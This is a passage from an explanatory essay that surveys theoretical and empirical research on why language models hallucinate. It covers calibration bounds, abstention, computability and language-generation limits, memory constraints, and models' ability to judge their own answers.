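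The method worked less well on two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating biographies late in training made the models hallucinate more, and repeating them early reduced hallucinations by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained this way may bring up the repeated facts too often. Their experiments are good evidence that calibration and truthfulness can conflict, but not that repeating data is a practical way to reduce hallucinations.

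### From writing statements to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to prompts, to answers such as "I don't know" and to errors with other causes. In its opening example, the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

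Their main idea is that writing a valid statement is, in a sense, harder than recognising one. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid statements from real text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are *E* plausible errors, a statement counts as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and as rejected otherwise. They then prove that

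error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − *V*/*E* − miscalibration

where *V* is the number of valid statements. When there are prompts, *V* is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and *E* is the smallest number of plausible errors.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a model can make in the test. One is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model gives any error it accepts a probability above 1/*E*. It therefore writes that error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

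The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 20% of real text, and therefore 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, statements with probabilities of 1/*E* or less must also make up 20% of what it writes. Valid statements can account for only a little of that 20%, because there are just *V* of them and none has a probability above 1/*E*. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases together gives the inequality.

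Suppose a calibrated model is asked for people's birthdays, and 20% of the questions concern people who were not in its training text. For each of these people, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all the dates, including the correct one. It classifies everyone else's birthday correctly, so its mistakes amount to 10% of the test. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%, just below the actual rate of 19.95%.

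Kalai and colleagues also prove a version that uses the singleton rate and fixes the earlier theorem's difficulty with birthdays. The amount subtracted falls from 82% to 2/364, or about 0.5%, plus a sample-size term that is also about 0.5% with a billion training examples. A singleton rate of 20% then guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9%, minus any miscalibration.

This theorem needs a weaker form of calibration than the earlier theorem does. Text that the model gives a probability above the threshold only has to make up the same share of the model's output as it does of real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards this, because it minimises the average of −log *p*. If the two shares differed, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together could lower that average. A model flexible enough to allow such a simple change should therefore end up close to calibrated.

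Some evidence suggests that this happens. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which both theoretical papers reproduce, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. But choosing among four options is much simpler than producing free text. Nobody has directly measured the theorem's kind of calibration in a large commercial model.

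### Which errors the reduction covers

The inequality applies to any cause of misjudged statements, not just missing facts. Some of these causes are much more permanent than others.

Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest for a language model to get right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares learning them to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it cannot learn one pet's birthday from the birthdays of others. Spelling and matching parentheses follow patterns, so large models rarely get them wrong. More training data can supply particular birthdays, but a bigger network cannot work out the ones that are missing.

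Other errors occur because the model is too weak for the task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. It must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. Current models don't make this mistake with pronouns, because they use much more of the sentence.

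Counting letters is a more recent example. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and found the single D. The two models probably had similar training data, so the error was a limitation of DeepSeek-V3, not of language models in general.

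Some tasks, such as decrypting a message without the key, need more computation than any computer can perform in a reasonable time. A model that always guesses the answer will usually be wrong, however intelligent it is. A model can also err on unusual questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead, if its training text contained few like them. It can also repeat false statements from its training text. The theorem excludes this last cause by assuming that all the training text is valid, so real base models may do worse than the bound.

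Only the first of these causes leads to the well-known claim about singletons. A high error rate in a real model doesn't show that the statistical minimum is high, since the model may be weak or its data bad.

### What happens without calibration

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, giving up calibration might prevent it. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined whether doing so is enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. For example, a model innovates when it invents a stranger's birthday, but not when it repeats Einstein's, which is in its training text.

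A false statement must be an innovation if all the training text is true, so hallucination always requires innovation. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse is almost always true as well. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. If *K* is the largest possible number of true statements and *U* is the number of unseen ones, then, for any δ between *K*/*U* and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

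hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(δ*U*))

Suppose there are a million unseen statements for every true one. At 99% confidence, the part in brackets is 0.9999. A model that innovates 5% of the time would therefore state falsehoods almost 5% of the time, whether or not it was calibrated.

So making a model miscalibrated helps only if it also makes the model produce fewer new statements. T5-small is consistent with this, because repeating some biographies made it less likely to produce anything else.

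One version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which makes fewer assumptions, includes an error term that grows with the number of training documents. With enough documents, that bound becomes useless, which left open the possibility that a very large training set could eliminate hallucination. The bound based on innovation has no such term, so it removes that possibility. More text may still help by turning some unseen facts into seen ones, but it cannot make the remaining innovations true.

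This generality weakens the bound when it is stated in terms of missing facts. To convert their result into that form, Das and Srivastava have to divide the missing mass by *K* + 1, which makes the guaranteed rate tiny when there are a million true facts. The bound is strong only when someone has measured the innovation rate itself.

The result also depends largely on its assumptions. If nearly all unseen statements are false and nothing distinguishes the true ones, a new statement will almost always be false. Those assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for most writing. A model that summarises a report in fresh words, or adds two numbers that nobody has added before, produces new statements that are usually true because they follow from something it has learned or been given. A real chatbot's innovation rate therefore can't be treated as its hallucination rate.

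Das and Srivastava tested a somewhat more realistic case by training simple models on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that judges called hallucinated. But the judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether a piece of text was or could be a review. Nobody checked whether the reviews were true, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors.

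Das and Srivastava suggest treating the documents a model retrieves as part of what it has seen. Retrieval then leaves fewer facts missing, but the model can still go beyond the documents and make something up. They also point out that feedback from people or programs that check the output could reduce hallucination without reducing innovation, because it supplies the information about truth that their model of the world leaves out.

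### Models that decline to answer

None of these theorems implies that a finished assistant must state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The program does not contradict the theorem, because it predicts ordinary text very poorly.

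A base model can also output "I don't know," and the 2025 theorem allows for this. But a calibrated base model outputs it only as often as it appears in similar places in the training text. People rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. The text mostly comes from people who knew the date or thought they did, so a model that imitates them will supply a date.

Post-training can change this by rewarding the model for declining to answer. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, worked out what a model could gain. If a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 9, then answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least 90%. On a yes-or-no question about a fact the model has never seen, half of its guesses earn 1 point and half lose 9, so guessing scores −4 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

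Jiang proves that, for facts without a pattern, no learner can guarantee a shortfall from a perfect score smaller than the worst-case expected missing mass. A model achieves this minimum by answering the questions whose answers it has seen and declining the rest. Declining doesn't shrink the gaps in its knowledge, but they lead to missing answers instead of wrong ones. A model that always guessed would fall short by five times as much.

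Declining to answer helps less when the usual answer is nearly always right. For example, a few products on a long list may have been recalled. A model that always answers "not recalled" will sometimes make a serious mistake, but one that declines whenever it has not seen the product will refuse many questions it could have answered correctly. Jiang shows that when such a list is long enough and its exceptions few enough, declining to answer cannot cut the loss by as much as half.

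Refusing every question would also prevent all hallucinations. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that what matters is how many questions a system can answer without hallucinating. In the birthday example, the loss is modest because a model that declines the 20% it has not seen still answers the other 80% correctly.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show that models can avoid many false answers by declining to answer. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones, but more than half of the answers it did give were still wrong.

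### "Mathematically inevitable"

Many people read the 2025 paper as a proof that hallucinations can never be eliminated. In *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, a post on a university library's blog, McKissock (2025) called them "an inherent mathematical inevitability of the system" and cited a Computerworld article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws".

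The paper gives the example of the database and calculator under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Even that heading is slightly too broad, because a poorly calibrated base model can also avoid hallucinating. In a post published two weeks before the Computerworld article, OpenAI listed "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception and replied that models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned in 2023 that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

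The title of the 2023 paper says that calibrated models "must hallucinate", and a reader who overlooks the word "calibrated" could easily conclude that hallucination is inevitable for every model. OpenAI's post also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have answers that nobody could determine. But a model can decline to answer those questions, which lowers its accuracy without making it state anything false.

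Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that survive post-training largely to tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Developers can change those tests, whereas they could only try to make hallucinations rarer if the mathematics made them inevitable in every system. McKissock's advice to check facts is still sound, since present models do state falsehoods, but the theorem does not mean they must continue to.

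### How many errors, but not where

The theorems set a minimum for the number of errors but show very little about how finely those errors are mixed with correct statements. Kalai and Vempala assume one fact per document, so no document can contain both true and false statements. Kalai and colleagues allow for longer answers, such as biographies, but count an answer with one false claim and an answer with forty as one error each.

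If 200 out of 1,000 biographies contain at least one falsehood and each biography makes 40 claims, the error rate per claim could be anywhere from 0.5% to 20%.

The theorems also leave open the possibility that errors can be told apart from correct statements. The abstract of the 2025 paper could suggest otherwise, since it states that hallucinations will arise if incorrect statements "cannot be distinguished from facts". In the birthday example, the model gives close to 100% probability to the birthday of someone in its training text and only 1/365, or about 0.3%, to any date for a stranger. That difference separates strangers from people in the training text, although the model has no way to pick out a stranger's true birthday from the 364 false ones.

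Anyone who could see those probabilities could discard every false birthday, though they would also lose the one guess in 365 that happened to be right. A calibrated base model could not avoid these errors, but its probabilities would flag every one. Readers who see only the text could not filter out the errors this way.

Real networks do not memorise this cleanly, and their probabilities are harder to interpret. A model can express the same fact in many ways, and the total probability is divided among them. A sentence may therefore have a low probability only because the model could have worded it differently.

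## Do limits of computation and memory make errors permanent?

A model that declines to answer can avoid the errors that the theorems about pretraining predict. Other researchers have looked for limits that no training could remove by studying what a program can compute, what it can learn from examples and how much it can store.

### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates in this world if it still gets at least one of the infinitely many questions wrong, however many correct examples it has trained on. The paper proves that for any list of models that a computer program could write out, there is a formal world in which all of them hallucinate.

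Their method is diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to prove that no list can contain every real number. Suppose four models answer four questions with whole numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 7 | **1** | 5 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 | **9** |
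| Truth A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Truth B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Truth A adds one to each answer in bold. If those are the correct answers, Model 1 is wrong on question 1, Model 2 on question 2, and so on. A fifth model would also be wrong if the correct answer to question 5 were its answer plus one. There are infinitely many questions, so this works even for an infinite list of models.

The models are wrong more often under Truth B, where the correct answer to question n is the smallest positive number that none of the first n models gives as its answer. Model 1 is therefore wrong from question 1 onwards, Model 2 from question 2 onwards, and so on, so every model on an infinite list is wrong on infinitely many questions.

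More training doesn't help, because the list has a separate row for each model after each number of training examples. The list can also include every program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Xu and colleagues put all existing language models in this group. A program that isn't on the list could still compute the answers by working through the table.

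The weakness of the argument is that Xu and colleagues construct the truth to contradict the models. In their proof, 2 is the right answer to question 3 only because the first three models said 1. They reason that the formal world is part of the real world, so nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models. But a proof that some possible truth defeats every model on a list doesn't establish that the actual truth does. They also prove that, for any list of computable truths that a program could write out, some model can learn whichever one is correct from finitely many examples and then make no errors.

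Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that a model that answers at least one question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world, though again that world need not be ours. Their theorem for individual models also doesn't apply to a model that gets information from a database or another outside source. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, nevertheless takes the theorem to mean that future models "will always exhibit some form of hallucination".

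The same argument applies to people, including the editors of an encyclopedia. If a person's answers fill a row of the table, there is a truth that contradicts them. Because this limit applies to every possible source, it cannot explain why a language model is less reliable than a reference book.

Xu and colleagues also asked five models to list every string of a given length made from the letters "a" and "b". The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so no polynomial-time program can complete the task once the strings are long enough. All five models, including a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, failed by the time the strings had seven letters. That list has only 128 entries, which a simple program could print at once, so the failures reveal a weakness of those models and not a limit of computation. The computational limit matters only for longer strings, and it applies to people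 too. Someone writing one string a second would need about 35,000 years to list all the strings of 40 letters.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No program can compute that truth, because such a program would itself be a model that never erred. But the researchers dispute whether an infinite number of errors matters.

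Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong will fail on infinitely many questions, but together those make up only about one in a million of the questions people ask.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and however people choose their questions. Their method memorises every question and answer in the training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. This works because very long questions are rare, and with enough data the method will have seen nearly all the short ones that people ask.

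The proof assumes that every training answer is correct and that users draw their questions from the same source as the training data. It also needs an enormous amount of data. Let *N* be the number of characters in the alphabet raised to the power of one more than the longest question the method tries to cover. To get an error rate below ε with probability 1 − ε, it is enough to have

(2*N*/ε) × ln(*N*/ε)

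training examples, provided that no more than a fraction ε/2 of questions are longer than that. With 26 letters and a space, questions of up to 20 characters and ε of 1%, the formula gives about 10<sup>34</sup> examples. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no cleverer method can avoid this exponential growth without assuming something about how language works.

They don't suggest that real models need that much data, because real language has patterns that a model can exploit. They argue that the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument, explains the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice. That reply succeeds, but a guarantee that requires 10<sup>34</sup> examples gives no reason to expect negligible error rates from any model that people could build, and it doesn't reduce the data needed to learn facts that follow no pattern.

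### Producing valid statements without knowing the rules

The diagonal argument puts almost no restriction on what the truth can be. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) asked what a program can achieve when it has a list of the possible truths. In their game, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, which can stand for all the valid statements on some subject. An opponent secretly picks one language from the list and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually revealing every one. After each string, the program must produce a string it has not yet seen, and it is never told whether that string belongs to the chosen language. The program wins if, from some point on, every string it produces does belong.

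Mark Gold had studied a harder game in 1967, in which the program must name the language. He proved that this is impossible in general, even for quite simple lists of possible languages. For example, suppose the languages are sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers, some with a first number and others running forever in both directions. Whenever the program settles on a first number, the opponent can reveal a smaller one. Producing valid numbers is much easier than identifying the sequence. After seeing 5 and 12, the program can safely continue with 19, 26 and 33, because every evenly spaced sequence that contains the first two also contains the others.

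Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a program can win for every countable list of languages, meaning one that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. At each step, the program considers one more language from the list and rules out any that lack a string the opponent has revealed. Among the remaining languages, it finds those contained in every remaining language earlier on the list, then produces a string from the last of them.

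For example, suppose that the list begins with these five languages:

1. all positive whole numbers
2. the even numbers
3. the multiples of 4
4. the multiples of 3
5. the numbers 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, plus every multiple of 1,000

The true language is the even numbers, and the opponent reveals 4, 8, 12 and 16. The program has now considered four languages and ruled out the multiples of 3. It produces 20 from the multiples of 4. That is the wrong language, but 20 is a valid answer because every multiple of 4 is even. The opponent then reveals 6, which rules out the multiples of 4. The fifth language contains everything revealed so far and lies inside the even numbers, so the program produces 1,000 from it, which is also valid.

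As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, the true language eventually joins this nested series permanently. Every language after it in the series is a subset of it, so the program can safely use any of them. But the program cannot detect when it has reached that stage, and nothing in the game limits how many errors it makes before then. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of examples is always enough when the list of candidate languages is finite, but there is no such fixed number for an infinite list.

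### The price of covering everything

The program in the example stayed accurate by narrowing its output to multiples of 1,000, which left out most even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed this conflict between accuracy and coverage and left open whether a better program could avoid it.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for many lists of languages, any program must either make errors or leave out valid strings. They say that a program has breadth if it can produce every valid string it hasn't yet seen. A program that only ever outputs "I am a language model" makes no errors but has no breadth. If a program had breadth and made no errors, the strings it could produce, together with those it had already seen, would be exactly the true language. Someone could then work out which language on the list was the true one by testing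 which strings the program could produce. Gold's result rules this out for many lists.

The proof requires a way to determine whether a program could ever produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that one exists for any program that writes one token at a time, including current language models. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later proved the impossibility for some lists without this requirement. Letting the program miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't remove the impossibility either, if the set of strings it can produce must eventually stop changing.

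But a program can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable list of languages if it also sees invalid strings marked as invalid. Valid examples can never rule out a language that is too large. If the true language is the even numbers, no even number rules out the set of all whole numbers, but learning that 7 is invalid does. Kalavasis and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. However, real feedback covers only a small sample of a model's possible mistakes, so it can't guarantee full breadth without errors.

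Full breadth is also more than anyone needs, since a chatbot doesn't have to be able to produce every true sentence. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei later showed that for every countable list of possible languages, there is a program that eventually stops making errors and still produces, over an endless run, at least half of the true language. No program can guarantee more than half, because the opponent may use up the rest as examples. So a program can't always have both accuracy and full breadth, but it can avoid errors from some point on by giving up a limited amount of breadth.

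### Right and wrong strings forever

A program loses the original game if it keeps making errors, however rarely. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang changed this rule in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (July 2026) to allow errors forever. They measure the share of the program's first *t* strings that are wrong. The program achieves an error rate of β if, for every number above β, this share eventually stays below that number as *t* grows. An error rate of zero still allows infinitely many errors, as long as they become rare enough.

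They first describe a collection of languages for which a program can reach an error rate of zero but can never stop making errors. The languages are built from a tree that splits in two at every level. The point at the top holds one string, each point on the second level holds two, each on the third holds three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path down the tree. Once the opponent reveals a string at some point, the program knows that the path goes through it and can safely produce the other strings there. But when the opponent reveals the last string at that point, the program has to guess which way the path turns next, and the opponent can always choose the other way.

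If both sides play well, the program makes one error per level. After 100 levels it has produced 5,050 strings and made 100 errors, a rate of about 2%. After 1,000 levels it has made 1,000 errors in 500,500 strings, or about 0.2%. The rate keeps falling towards zero, but the program never stops making errors.

If every point holds four strings instead, the opponent can force an error in every fourth string, and a careful program does no worse. Panigrahi and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the tree to construct, for any error rate above zero, a collection for which that rate is the lowest a program can achieve. The extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers. The opponent can prevent the program from ever producing a valid number by always revealing a number larger than any that either side has mentioned.

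Allowing a program more errors does not necessarily let it cover more of the true language. Panigrahi and colleagues describe one collection of languages for which a program can eventually stop making errors but can guarantee only a vanishing share of the true language. Allowing more errors, however many, doesn't raise that share. They also find that for every error rate above zero and every share up to one half, some collection has exactly those two limits.

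Every collection that forces endless errors is uncountable, meaning it contains too many languages to put in a numbered list. This is Cantor's result again, since a path is an endless series of left and right turns. The languages that computer programs can define are countable, so for any list of them, a program can eventually stop making errors. The tree is a better model of an endless supply of arbitrary facts, where earlier turns don't help predict the next one. This resembles the argument that a model must guess a stranger's birthday, except that here the opponent picks the worst case.

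In both trees, the program's output permanently mixes right and wrong strings, as critics say language models' output does, but the program can easily identify the errors. It guesses only when it has run out of strings at a point it knows is on the path, and it can check when that happens. The rules require a string at every step. If the program could pass instead, it would avoid every error and still produce a valid string at three steps out of four in the second tree.

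### What limited memory does to facts

In a February 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG files save space by discarding some of an image's detail, and the program that displays the file fills in an approximation. Chiang also described a photocopier that copied a floor plan and labeled three rooms of different sizes with the same area. To save memory, the machine had stored one label and reused it for others that looked similar. The copy was sharp, so nobody could see the mistake without the original.

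Chiang's comparison explains why a model with limited memory makes errors, but not why it makes confident errors instead of expressing uncertainty about the facts it has forgotten. Guo and Li (2026) address that question in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. Their model learns a set of facts that follow no pattern, such as the ISBNs of books. Given a claim, it then outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be one of those facts. All the training data are correct, and every claim outside the training data counts as false, so the model never has to guess about a fact it hasn't seen. Its only limitation is memory.

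Guo and Li prove that when false claims vastly outnumber facts, the minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of false claims. This is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*Q*) over the facts, where *P* is the probability that a fact gets a particular score and *Q* is the probability that a false claim gets the same score.

A standard example is the Bloom filter, a method from 1970 for storing a set compactly. It accepts every item in the set but also accepts a fraction ε of everything else. A fact gets a score of 1 with certainty and a false claim gets it with probability ε, so the minimum memory is log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits per fact. If the filter may accept 1% of false claims, that is log<sub>2</sub>(100), or about 6.6 bits. (Actual Bloom filters use somewhat more than the minimum.)

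To see where the logarithm comes from, imagine a long numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts any given claim with probability 1%. The chance that a rule accepts all *n* facts is 0.01<sup>*n*</sup>, so the first rule to do so is typically around number 100<sup>*n*</sup>. Writing down its number takes about 6.6*n* bits. Anyone with the same list can then look up the rule and recognise every fact, but the rule also accepts 1% of all other claims.

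The table applies this to a million facts among a trillion plausible claims.

| Share of false claims accepted | Minimum bits per fact | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 100 billion |
| 1% | 6.6 | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 100 million |
| None | about 21.4 | 0 |

Each tenfold cut in the share of false claims a model accepts requires another 3.3 bits per fact. At a share of 1%, the model accepts 10,000 false claims for every true one. This share matters even when a fact has few false alternatives. A model that accepted 1% of false birthdays would accept three or four wrong dates for each person, along with the right one.

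### Why confident errors can be the best use of memory

A model could also use its 6.6 bits in other ways, such as remembering only some of the facts. Guo and Li compare strategies by log loss, the kind of penalty developers use in pretraining. The penalty is −ln *x* for giving a fact a score of *x*, and −ln(1 − *x*) for giving that score to a false claim. Confidently rejecting a fact therefore brings a very large penalty, which becomes infinite at a score of zero.

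Suppose a test contains equal numbers of facts and false claims. A model that accepts all the facts and 1% of the false claims does best by giving everything it accepts a score of 0.99 and everything else zero. Its average penalty is about 0.03. A second model uses more memory to remember half the facts perfectly, but can't tell the other half from false claims. It does best by giving everything it doesn't recognise a score of about 0.33, and its average penalty is about 0.48. A model that gave every claim a score of 0.5 would have an average penalty of 0.69.

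Guo and Li prove that the first strategy is the only optimal one when memory is limited. The best model assigns the same high confidence to every fact and to some false claims, and zero confidence to all other false claims. They report the same tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger language models trained further on made-up identifiers and real ISBNs.

Of these arguments, this one best supports the critics' claim that nothing distinguishes the errors from facts. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a low probability, but here the model gives a false claim exactly the same score as a fact, so its confidence can't separate them. The score of 0.99 is calibrated on the test, because 99% of the claims that receive it there are true, but across all trillion claims in the table, almost none of those with that score would be true.

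Raising the threshold for accepting a claim can't get around the limit, because it only exchanges one kind of mistake for another. With the same 6.6 bits per fact, a filter allowed to reject 10% of the facts can cut the share of false claims it accepts from 1% to about 0.4%. The user would see fewer hallucinations, but the model would more often refuse to answer questions it could have got right.

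The theorem's most doubtful assumption for large models is that memory is scarce. At 21.4 bits each, a billion facts could be stored exactly in about 2.7 gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of a model with 176 billion weights stored at two bytes each. Guo and Li respond that the memory available for arbitrary facts is far smaller than the whole network. They argue that training methods discourage pure memorisation, and that grammar and reasoning need the same weights and usually take priority because they reduce the loss more. That is plausible, but it makes the limit partly a result of how developers train models. Guo and Li expect further training on such facts to increase the memory a model uses for them.

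Retrieval removes the shortage of memory by letting a model look facts up. A model that can search a library catalogue doesn't need to memorize ISBNs; it only has to search and copy the number correctly. Guo and Li give this as the reason that retrieval reduces hallucinations, and Xu and colleagues exempt models with outside sources from their theorem for a similar reason. In Chiang's example, retrieval is like keeping the original floor plan next to the photocopier. The model can still pick the wrong document or misread the right one, but those errors don't come from a limit on how many facts its weights can hold.

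## Does the model itself register which statements are doubtful?

Researchers can separate many of a language model's errors from its correct statements using signals that the reader never sees. If nothing inside a model differed between the two, examining the network would not help find the errors. Guo and Li's theorem on memory raises the possibility that there is no such difference in some cases, since it describes a model that gives some false claims exactly the same confidence as facts. Some philosophers had already taken the broader view that language models have no concern for truth and produce true and false statements in the same way.

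### The bullshit argument

In Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this account to ChatGPT and argued that it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, they argued, then it does not intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that reads like a person's.

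They call such output "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are less sure that ChatGPT produces this, because that depends on the disputed question of whether a program can intend anything. On their account, correct answers are bullshit too. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something unusual happens when a model states a falsehood, whereas the program is doing what it always does. They accept that a good imitator of human writing will be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely sentences.

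Others have questioned whether the concept of bullshit applies to language models at all. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, points out that the competing philosophical accounts of bullshit assume that bullshitters have mental states. The Glasgow philosophers' "soft" version avoids this problem by requiring only a lack of concern for truth. They acknowledge that a rock lacks this concern too, but reply that ChatGPT differs because it produces text that looks like assertions.

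Even if the argument succeeds, errors may still be detectable from inside the model. A thermometer doesn't care about temperature, but its reading still depends on it. Similarly, a model that predicts text well assigns far more probability to a birthday it has learned than to a guess at a stranger's. This is compatible with the Glasgow philosophers' view that the output is bullshit, but it conflicts with some critics' stronger claim that nothing could mark the errors, which experiments can test.

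### Asking a model about its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They took the probability the model gave to "(A)" as its confidence in the answer. Anthropic built the models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights.

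Asked this way without examples, the models gave most answers a probability of being correct near 50%, and these probabilities were poorly calibrated. Calibration improved when the prompt contained 20 worked examples. The models also judged short answers better when the prompt included several of their own attempts at the question. For a question about the third US president, these might include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Models judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own, probably because the mistakes a model makes are ones it also rates as plausible.

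Researchers usually score signals like this by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose someone flags every statement whose confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct statements. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct statements flagged, and the area under it equals the chance that a random correct statement has higher confidence than a random wrong one. If two correct statements have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the correct statement has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Steyvers and colleagues' readers scored about 0.6 on this measure.

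Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share of correct answers as the target. The table gives AUROC scores for the largest model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
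| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped a model predict its success on other tasks, but much less on some than on others. Even where it ranked questions well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, its confidence could be badly off. On arithmetic, the average squared gap between the trivia-trained model's confidence and the outcome was 0.19, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50% confidence. Training on all four tasks cut the gap to 0.04.

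A model might predict well whether its answers will be right by learning which questions are generally hard, without registering anything about its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small, so much of what the predictions capture is probably general difficulty. Still, the predictions did not depend on the question alone. The predicted chance of a correct answer rose when the prompt included a document with relevant information, even though the training had used bare questions.

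### Confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's calibration got worse in post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after.

Kadavath and colleagues found the same kind of damage in a model trained on human ratings, but they largely repaired it with one adjustment. They divided the logarithms of the model's probabilities by 2.5, then converted the results back into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two options, a confidence of 95% becomes about 76%. The adjustment keeps such two-option answers in the same order of confidence, so it adds no information about which are wrong. Training on the ratings had mainly made the model exaggerate its confidence. They warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities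 in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

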